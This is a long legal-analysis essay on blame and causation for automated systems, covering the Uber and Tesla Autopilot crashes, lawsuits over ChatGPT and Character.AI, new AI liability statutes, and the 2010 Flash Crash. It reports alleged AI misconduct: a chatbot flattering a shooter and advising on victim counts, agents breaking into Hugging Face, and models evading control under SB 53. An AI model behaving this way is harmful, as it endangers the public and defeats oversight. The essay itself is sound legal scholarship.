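Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash to illustrate structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), nine months before the NTSB published its report. They wrote that commentators at first blamed the car's unreliable vision, but that later investigations showed the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit.

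The NTSB's findings support part of this. The car had two emergency braking systems, which the essay treats as one. The first was Volvo's, and it switched off whenever Uber's software took control. The second was part of Uber's software and worked only within the limits described above.

Volvo's system would probably have prevented the collision or made it less severe. It detected pedestrians itself, so it did not depend on how Uber's software classified Herzberg. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements and found that its brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which its brakes were designed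 to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and the same model of Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

Uber's own brake could not have helped much without a better prediction. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before, when the car was about 22 metres away, based on its recorded speeds. Stopping from 43 mph at Uber's braking limit of 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) takes about 27 metres. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres, but only if the brakes reached full force at once. The car's poor perception, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had set aside as an explanation, was therefore an important part of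 why the crash happened, because the software did not interpret the radar data correctly in time for the brake to be of much use.

The NTSB also recorded different motives from those in the essay. Both companies said that the Volvo system's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each might misread the other's signals, and that the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Uber did cite false alarms, as the essay's account would suggest, but to explain the pause in its own braking. The NTSB did not report that anyone had disabled a brake to impress a rival or the chief executive.

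This neither confirms nor refutes the competitive motive. Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems by December 2018, nine months after the crash, so the obstacle had been time and effort. Pressure to show quick progress could explain why nobody had done the work earlier, but confirming that would require testimony or internal records from the engineers.

### The operator as a crumple zone

Only Vasquez, the operator and the nearest person in the causal chain, was criminally charged. In March 2019, Yavapai County prosecutor Sheila Polk, who was handling the case, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and sent the question of the operator's liability back for more investigation. The NTSB had not yet published its findings on the company's safety culture. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to a lesser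 charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

After Bhopal, the magistrate also looked for people who had control over what they did, but he convicted managers up to the company's chairman for failing to act on known defects. In Tempe, the managers who removed the second operator and did not watch the recordings never faced trial, so no court decided whether their omissions were criminal. Under the same stop rule, the search for a cause can end with the driver or with the company's leaders, depending on whose omissions prosecutors choose to examine.

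People like Vasquez can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even though the operator had only limited control over what the system did.

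One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the state of a valve, partly because a control panel light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, not whether it had closed. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice handling because of automation.

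Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because the danger was visible through the windscreen and a touch of the brake would have disengaged the software. It is fair to blame her for not looking. Elish's idea better fits the job Uber gave her. The company had removed a second operator and a working automatic brake, and its software waited a second for her to act without alerting her. Uber had made her the last defence against failures it expected, in a task that people are known to do badly. Although she can deserve blame, she may also have received some that belonged to others.

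### The dropped phone in Key Largo

The Key Largo crash also began with a distracted driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steers the car and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead, but it requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly injured.

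McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away and that nothing had prevented him from stopping. These admissions appear in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts that both sides mostly accepted before the trial in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

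McGee had also been pressing the accelerator. Autopilot would not go above 45 mph on that road by itself, and when he overrode the limit 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither warned him about them nor applied its emergency brakes. The two sides disagreed about whether his foot on the accelerator had disabled the brakes.

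The plaintiffs, Benavides's estate and Angulo, argued that Tesla had helped create the situation in three ways. First, Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. The manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Autopilot still engaged on this two-lane country road. Second, Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. In the three months that McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against him for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the final trip. Third, the car did not brake for a vehicle parked outside its lane.

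After a fatal crash involving Autopilot in 2016, the NTSB had already recommended that six carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla did not respond. NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, and that the name suggested the driver was not in control.

The plaintiffs also relied on Tesla's marketing. In a commercial, Tesla had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the radar would make the car brake for anything dense, even an alien spaceship. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk, which weakens the case that these statements helped cause the crash. He did know the name Autopilot, and had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's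 website, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

It is unclear what McGee believed. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but also that he thought the car would stop for a parked car. These can both be true of a driver who knows the rules but has come to rely on the car anyway. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, which suggests that outright misunderstanding was less common.

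### Tesla's case against its driver

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. Blaming the driver had worked before. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the jury cleared the company in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. In *Benavides*, however, the people suing had not been driving.

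In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee had overridden or ignored every safety feature in the car, and that no vehicle in the world in 2019 would have stopped for him. On this view, the design was not a factual cause of the crash at all, which is a stronger claim than that McGee's recklessness superseded any fault in the design. Tesla also warned that such verdicts would discourage carmakers from adding safety features, since any feature might embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others.

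The claim about other cars applies only to the complaint about braking. A car that did not allow Autopilot on that road, or locked out a driver with a record like McGee's, would have intervened long before he dropped the phone. Tesla replied that no 2019 car had all the features the plaintiffs' experts wanted, and that none of those features would have changed how McGee behaved.

It is harder to know what McGee would have done without Autopilot. People drop phones in ordinary cars too, and other drivers have run the same stop sign. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, thought he had reached down because he trusted the car to cover for him, but she conceded that she could not know whether he would have been holding his phone without Autopilot. She also thought that changes Tesla made in a later recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because the car would probably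 have suspended his use of Autopilot by that day. Civil plaintiffs need only show that a claim is more likely true than not, so a jury could accept her view without being certain of it. Still, there was much stronger evidence that McGee could have avoided or lessened the crash by watching the road, since everyone agreed on that.

One of the plaintiffs' experts even accepted that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds. But Tesla's opportunities had come earlier, over three months in which its system recorded his inattention and let him continue. Assigning responsibility based only on the last few seconds will always favour the company, because its engineers made their choices long before.

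### The verdict and its arithmetic

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) calls this the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

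The jury valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million, as Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports, and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla owed its percentage of these compensatory damages, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) = $42.57 million

$42.57 million + $200 million = $242.57 million

Tesla would therefore have owed the $200 million, which was most of its bill, in addition to its share of the losses, whatever that share was.

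### What 67% and 33% compare

The percentages, two-thirds for McGee and the rest for Tesla, cannot measure how much of the death each caused if both were but-for causes, as the verdict implies. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* describes the driver's distraction as a but-for cause and says that holding Tesla liable meant finding that its product was a cause too. Benavides would have lived if McGee had looked up, or if a better design had kept him from relying on Autopilot. Either change alone would have prevented the death, so each cause has a claim to 100% of it, like the lightning and the dry leaves in a forest fire.

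Some harms can be divided among their causes. If two factories empty 67 and 33 barrels of the same poison into a lake, and each barrel kills the same number of fish, the barrel counts measure how much of the harm each factory caused. A single death can't be divided this way, and no inspection of the wreck could have shown that Tesla caused a third of the collision.

The jurors were comparing how far each party had fallen short of what it should have done. The American Law Institute advises juries to consider the nature of each party's conduct, including how aware it was of the risk, and the strength of the causal connection to the harm. The second factor mostly concerns how direct or remote the connection was, so nearness matters again, and it is likely to count against the driver. Jurors do not have to explain their figures, so nobody can say how much of McGee's 67% reflects worse conduct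 and how much reflects his being closer to the crash.

The two kinds of fault are also hard to compare. McGee was careless for a few seconds, and had often been careless before. The complaint against Tesla concerned engineering and warnings that applied to every car of the same design. A jury has to divide the fault between them by percentage, without a common unit for measuring the two.

The same account of what caused the crash could leave Tesla owing a third of the losses, all of them or none, depending on the legal rule. Under the older rule of full liability for each wrongdoer, the plaintiffs could have collected the entire $129 million from Tesla, less anything McGee had paid. If McGee had been the injured person and had sued Tesla himself, his 67% share of the fault would have left him with nothing in most states, as the Marquette post points out.

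In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, listed the case as still pending in July 2026.

The percentages are part of that dispute. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver mainly responsible and still awarded $200 million in punitive damages. These findings can be consistent, because the percentages compare the two parties' responsibility, while punitive damages depend on how bad one party's conduct was in itself. A company that behaved very badly could still receive the smaller share if the driver behaved worse.

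Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla says the limit should be based on the $42.57 million in compensatory damages that remains after subtracting the driver's share. That would limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, a cut of $72 million. A limit based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages would be $387 million, which would leave the punitive damages unchanged.

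## Chatbot lawsuits and AI statutes: when a person acts between the system and the harm

In the Key Largo crash, the driver who came between Tesla's software and the victims was careless. In several recent lawsuits against chatbot companies, the person who came between the chatbot and the harm acted on purpose, to kill others or themselves. These cases are harder for plaintiffs because courts have traditionally held that a free and deliberate act ends the liability of anyone who contributed earlier, while a careless act usually does not.

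### The Florida State University suit

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty to murder, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting*. *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026) reports that his trial will not begin until June 2027.

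In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court. She alleges that ChatGPT helped Ikner plan the attack. According to News4Jax (2026), her complaint alleges that the chatbot was sycophantic and reinforced Ikner's beliefs, that it told him how many victims are often enough to bring national news coverage, and that OpenAI failed to flag the conversations for human review. Her claims against the company include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment.

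OpenAI denies wrongdoing. According to PBS, a spokesman said that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful.

In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has since argued that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December. A judge deciding such a motion must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so even a ruling against OpenAI would not establish that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

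By June, OpenAI faced more than 20 suits over harms that plaintiffs blamed on ChatGPT, including some from families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (WNYC, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). In August, a survivor of the FSU shooting also sued, claiming that ChatGPT helped plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

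### Whether ChatGPT made a difference

OpenAI's public answer is partly an argument about factual cause. If the gunman could have found the same facts with a search engine, he might have carried out the same attack without ChatGPT.

This argument does not cover everything Joshi alleges. Encouragement is harder to replace than information, because a search engine can supply the same facts without agreeing with the person who looks them up. For the alleged failure to flag the conversations to count as a cause, Joshi would have to show that a reviewer would have recognised the danger and told the police, and that the police would have acted in time. A court faces the same difficulty with the crewman who falls from a tug that has no life preserver.

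The but-for test could also be too easy to pass. Suppose that one answer influenced only the hour of the attack. At another hour, the gunman would have met different people, and Chabba would probably have lived. But the same is true of a red traffic light that delayed the gunman on his way. As with the speeding driver and the lorry, Lipton would ask whether the earlier event made such a harm more likely. Unlike a traffic light, advice that steers an attacker towards a crowd makes such a harm more likely.

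### What OpenAI could have known

The shooter acted deliberately, which might have ended the case against OpenAI under the traditional doctrine. Under the Restatement Third, OpenAI could still be liable, as a landlord can be for leaving a front door without a lock, if Joshi shows that the chatbot's design was careless because users might plan violence with it.

Her claim of negligent entrustment assumes that someone else did the damage. The usual example is lending a car to a driver who is obviously drunk. The driver's conduct cannot defeat the claim by itself, since it is what the lender should have worried about. But the lender is liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the driver was dangerous. OpenAI therefore answers the claim directly when it says it could not have known what the gunman planned.

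Joshi said publicly that OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. She was talking about the risk that some user would eventually commit violence, while OpenAI was talking about what this user intended, so both could be right. The result may depend on how broadly a judge describes the danger, as with the farm worker and the rats.

I think the narrow description suits some of her claims and the broad one suits others. A company has to know which user is dangerous before it can warn the police, but it can train a chatbot not to flatter people who describe violent plans knowing only that some users will describe them. OpenAI's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that it should have warned someone than against the claim that it designed ChatGPT badly.

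A court might not reach the question of causation. In the complaint, Joshi anticipates a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. That defence would depend largely on whether sentences that ChatGPT composes are someone else's content. The First Amendment argument could also end some claims without a ruling on causation.

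State governments have found a way to sue that depends less on the gunman's role. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). To show that a company misled the public, a state generally does not have to prove that the product caused a particular death. The states can therefore point to distal causes that would be hard to connect to one shooting. They allege, for example, that OpenAI rushed releases without enough testing and made its models sycophantic to keep people using them.

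Florida has gone furthest. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). The state sued the company in June, and a federal judge later sent the suit back to state court without deciding who caused the shooting (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier is also proposing a law that would fine companies whose chatbots participate in crimes and require them to pay victims (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). If it passed, courts would still have to decide when a chatbot "participates" in a crime that a person commits.

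### When the victim's own act comes last

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a companion service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the company behind the service, Character Technologies. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) summarises her allegation that the chatbot's humanlike design and lack of safeguards contributed to the decline in his mental health.

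American courts have often treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions such as when the defendant's wrong caused the mental condition that led to it. Garcia's allegations are close to that exception. If the chatbot damaged her son's judgement, his suicide was partly a result of the product rather than an independent event. A court is also less likely to treat his act as fully free because he was a child.

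In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot's design was a legal cause of the death. The Bhopal litigation also settled without a ruling on legal cause.

Joshi's allegation that ChatGPT reinforced Ikner's beliefs resembles Garcia's, but it would be harder to use in the same way. A court would hesitate to say that flattery made an adult's decision to shoot strangers less than free, especially while prosecutors in the same city were seeking the death penalty for it. On the other hand, Joshi's husband was a bystander, so nobody can argue that he contributed to his own death or broke the chatbot's terms of use.

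OpenAI made such an argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old boy filed after his suicide in 2025. The company responded that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had at least contributed to his death. The triad uses the same word, but in product law misuse does not by itself decide liability. A manufacturer may still have to design for misuse it can foresee, so a court could accept OpenAI's description and still hold the company liable.

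### Making unpredictability the developer's problem

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects developers to argue that the particular way their system caused an injury was too novel to foresee. The article is about autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. In one example, an agent that controls a home's appliances turns on the stove while the resident is asleep, and something nearby catches fire.

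Abungu replies that the unpredictability comes from the developers' own decisions to favor designs that perform well over designs that people can understand and predict. Abungu calls these decisions "abstraction choices" and argues that it would be unfair to let developers escape liability by pointing to a problem they created.

The proposed reform depends on the stages of a negligence claim. A court asks whether the defendant owed a duty of care, then whether it breached that duty, and then whether the breach was a factual and legal cause of the harm. Foreseeability can come up at several of these stages, but a judge normally decides duty, so a narrow view of foreseeability there can end a case before a jury hears it. Abungu wants courts to accept at the duty stage that agents may cause physical injury "through misalignment, malfunction, or misuse", without asking whether anyone could have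 foreseen the exact sequence. Courts would still examine the details when deciding breach and legal cause, which would keep liability within limits.

According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil would instead broaden foreseeability at the stage of legal cause, and hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. Maarten Herbosch also thinks that a foreseeable category of harm should be enough, and that negligence law needs only limited changes.

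Abungu's reform would help answer OpenAI's argument that it had no duty, but the reasoning behind it only partly fits the Florida case. In the stove example, the unpredictable part is the agent, which its developer built. In the Florida case, OpenAI says that it could not predict the gunman. OpenAI did build the system that answered him, so the argument about abstraction choices applies to a claim that ChatGPT responded badly, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should have known what he was going to do.

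### Why a developer might prefer not to look

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also defends negligence as the main basis for liability, in this case for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. One reason is that negligence law takes account of a technology's benefits to people who never pay the developer. A rule that made even careful developers pay for every harmful use would do this less well.

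Ramakrishnan would also make breach easier to prove. Under this proposal, a plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless if the model behaved much as a person would in committing a crime or an intentional wrong. In the Florida case, this might depend on whether ChatGPT knowingly helped a killer, so far as that can be said of a chatbot, or only answered questions that would have looked harmless coming from anyone else. Joshi would still have to prove that the answers contributed to her husband's death.

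Ramakrishnan mainly warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If a company tests whether its model helps violent users and finds that it does, the result is evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Without the test, the company could more plausibly say it did not know. Because society relies heavily on developers to discover these risks, Ramakrishnan considers liability after the event "in certain respects perverse" and calls for regulation beforehand, with the government or neutral experts checking that developers are looking for the risks.

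The October suits against OpenAI illustrate this drawback. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite the company's own admissions about an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to admit less. But one example can't show how strong this effect is, and liability also gives companies a reason to look for problems they can fix cheaply before anyone gets hurt.

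Abungu's reform could weaken the incentive that worries Ramakrishnan. If courts treated physical injury from agents as foreseeable in general, a developer would gain less from ignorance. It would still gain something, because internal test results would remain important evidence for a jury deciding whether the company had been careless.

### Statutes that decide part of the question in advance

Legislatures can settle some of these questions before any harm occurs. Four recent laws do so, and they differ most in how they treat cases where a person acts after the AI system.

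**California's AB 316**, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. These defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In tort law terms, the AI system's own behaviour cannot be a superseding cause that relieves them of liability. They can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The act would matter in Abungu's stove example, or in a case like California's November 2026 suit over the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not stop a company from blaming a gunman.

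**California's SB 53**, which took effect on the same day, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Because a material contribution is enough, no one has to decide whether the model or the attacker was "the" cause.

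The act limits this broad language to cases where the model gave "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Helping someone plan a shooting does not qualify, however many people die. The act also excludes information publicly available elsewhere in a "substantially similar form". OpenAI used the same idea in its public answer about the Florida shooting, but the company has to persuade a court that public availability matters, whereas SB 53 makes the exclusion a rule.

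**New York's RAISE Act** originally had an explicit rule for harm inflicted by an intervening person. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. If a person inflicted the harm, it counted as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm by reasonable means, such as a different design or better security.

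This clause combined several rules that courts and investigators use separately. The last condition is close to Rasmussen's rule for improving a system, because it traces the harm back to the developer only if the developer could have fixed something. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's SB 53. The amended act largely follows that law, and the amendment appears to have removed the clause on intervening human actors along with the old definition of critical harm.

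**The EU's Product Liability Directive** goes further than the American laws because it gives victims a right to compensation. It covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court must presume the causal link if the victim proves a defect and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with it. It must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. The company may rebut either presumption.

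Under the directive, the company's liability to the victim may not be "reduced or disallowed" because a third party's act helped cause the damage, and the rule has no exception for deliberate acts. One of the directive's examples is an attacker who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. The company can try to recover some of the money from the third party, but the victim does not have to wait for it to do so. If the injured person was also at fault, however, a court can reduce the company's liability. In a suicide case, a European court might therefore still have to compare the victim's conduct with the product's defect.

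This directive may not clearly cover harm from chatbots. Under its preamble, software is a product but information is not. A company could argue that the harm came from the meaning of the chatbot's sentences, not from a defect in the software. A victim could reply that weak safeguards are a defect in the software, regardless of what the chatbot said.

### A larger attack

Suppose a man with no scientific training gets expert-level advice from an AI model, uses it to make a biological weapon, and kills 60 people.

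| Rule | What it would do |
|---|---|
| American negligence law, under the Restatement Third | Could make both the attacker and the developer liable, if the developer's safeguards were careless because of this danger |
| AB 316 | Nothing, if the developer blames the attacker and not the model |
| SB 53 | Treats the danger as a catastrophic risk; the state can seek penalties if the developer broke its duties, but victims get no claim for damages |
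| RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it | Would not have counted the attack as a critical harm, since there were fewer than 100 victims |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 |
| EU directive | Makes the developer liable for the victims' full losses if a defect in the model was a cause |

Small changes to the story would change the legal results. If the man had used guns, SB 53 would no longer apply. If he had used only facts he could have found in a library, SB 53 would exclude them, and in a negligence case the developer could argue that its model made no difference. If an AI agent had carried out the attack by itself, AB 316 would prevent the developer from using the agent's autonomy as a defence.

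A company can't pay more than it owns, so no rule about causation would ensure that victims of a very large attack would be fully compensated. For such attacks, duties that apply beforehand matter more than rules for dividing the losses.

SB 53 could still affect a lawsuit for damages, although it doesn't create a right to sue. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that had published such an assessment would struggle to argue in court that an attack of this kind was unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan expects companies to avoid producing this kind of evidence, but SB 53 requires large developers to produce it.

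## The Flash Crash, 2010: one event attributed to accident, misuse and structure

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 5% in less than five minutes, with no news to explain it. Regulators first blamed a fund company's automated sell order, which took no account of the price. Five years later, they charged a London trader with helping to cause the crash through fake orders. Economists have also examined the market itself and the fast automated traders who did much of its business. In the terms of the triad, the crash has been attributed to accident, misuse and structure. Nobody died, and prices mostly recovered within the hour, but the evidence for each attribution is unusually detailed.

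### Thirteen minutes of selling

The crash began in the E-mini, an index future that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). An index future is a contract whose value depends on where a share index will stand on a set date. The E-mini is based on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and one contract was worth about $55,000 that day. A fund that owns shares can protect itself against a fall by selling E-minis, because its gains on the futures then offset its losses on the shares.

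Traders' standing offers to buy and sell make up the order book. Everyone can see the offers within ten price steps, or ticks, of the current price. A market is liquid when people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. Much of the E-mini's liquidity came from intermediaries, who buy contracts from people in a hurry to sell, and soon resell them. The busiest intermediaries were high-frequency traders, who seldom hold many contracts for long and whose programs can act within milliseconds.

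The following timeline combines three sources: the regulators' joint report of September 2010, quoted at length in Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* (2017); the criminal complaint reprinted in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* (2015); and the order-book analysis in Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin's *The Flash Crash* (2016). Times are Eastern.

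| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:17 p.m. | Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, starts a long run of large sell orders that he means to cancel |
| 2:32 | The fund company Waddell & Reed starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:40 | Sarao cancels the large orders |
| About 2:42 | The E-mini begins its steepest fall, losing nearly 5% in three and a half minutes |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day; the CME pauses trading for five seconds |
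| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier price |

The fall spread to shares. Accenture's dropped from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51 within four minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

### An order that ignored the price

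Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, wrote the joint report. They described a market in which traders were nervous and liquidity was falling, and then an order from Waddell & Reed that produced the largest change in any trader's daily E-mini position that year.

The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how little time it took. If trading doubled, so did the program's selling. But trading volume also rises when intermediaries pass the same contracts back and forth without wanting to keep them, so the program could sell faster even when there were few lasting buyers. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC, CFTC Issues Report on May 6, 2010* (2010) reprints the regulators' warning that volume is not a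 reliable sign of liquidity.

The exchange, CME Group (2010), objected that the order was a legitimate hedge for a $75 billion portfolio and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading and less than 9% while it was running. Those percentages compare the order with total trading, the same misleading measure that the program used. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, including the day of the crash. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, so most of them had to go to other kinds of buyers, who wanted a lower price.

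In this account, the crash was an accident. The company wanted protection against falling shares, its program ran as instructed, and nobody intended the result. But the regulators did not treat the order as the whole explanation. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit", and pointed to the bad economic news from Europe that had unsettled traders all day.

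### A trader who meant to cancel

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) accused Sarao of doing this for over five years. His program typically placed four to six very large sell orders at once, a few ticks above the best asking price. The orders were visible to other traders but unlikely to result in a sale. When the price moved, the program moved the orders too.

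On the day of the crash he kept such orders in the book for more than two hours, ending with six orders of 600 contracts each. According to the criminal complaint, the orders made up 20% to 29% of all the E-minis on offer, and he changed them more than 19,000 times without selling any contracts through them. He made about $879,000 that day.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, as Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Fraud, Spoofing* reports. In the civil case, he admitted everything in the CFTC's complaint, including that he had contributed to the conditions behind the crash. Some journalists made a stronger claim. DW's *'Flash crash' trader pleads guilty in US* (2016) reported that his spoofing had "triggered" the crash.

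His admission is good evidence of his intent but weak evidence that he caused the crash, because he had no special knowledge of how other traders' programs had responded to his orders. He also had to accept the CFTC's account to settle the case, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) barred him from publicly denying it. The size of his penalty doesn't show that he caused the crash either. Hedgeweek's *US Federal Court orders Sarao to pay over USD38m for price manipulation* gives the penalty as $25,743,174.52, exactly twice the trading profits he had to give up, so it appears to be based on his gains, not on anyone's losses on 6 May.

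Aldrich and colleagues tested how much Sarao's orders contributed to the crash. Using 34 trading days from 2010 and 2011, they estimated how the price changed in the five seconds after sell orders appeared in the part of the order book he used. Adding 2,400 contracts, his usual amount, lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The market fell about 500 basis points in the crash, roughly 37,000 times as much. They concluded that Sarao was probably not a but-for cause.

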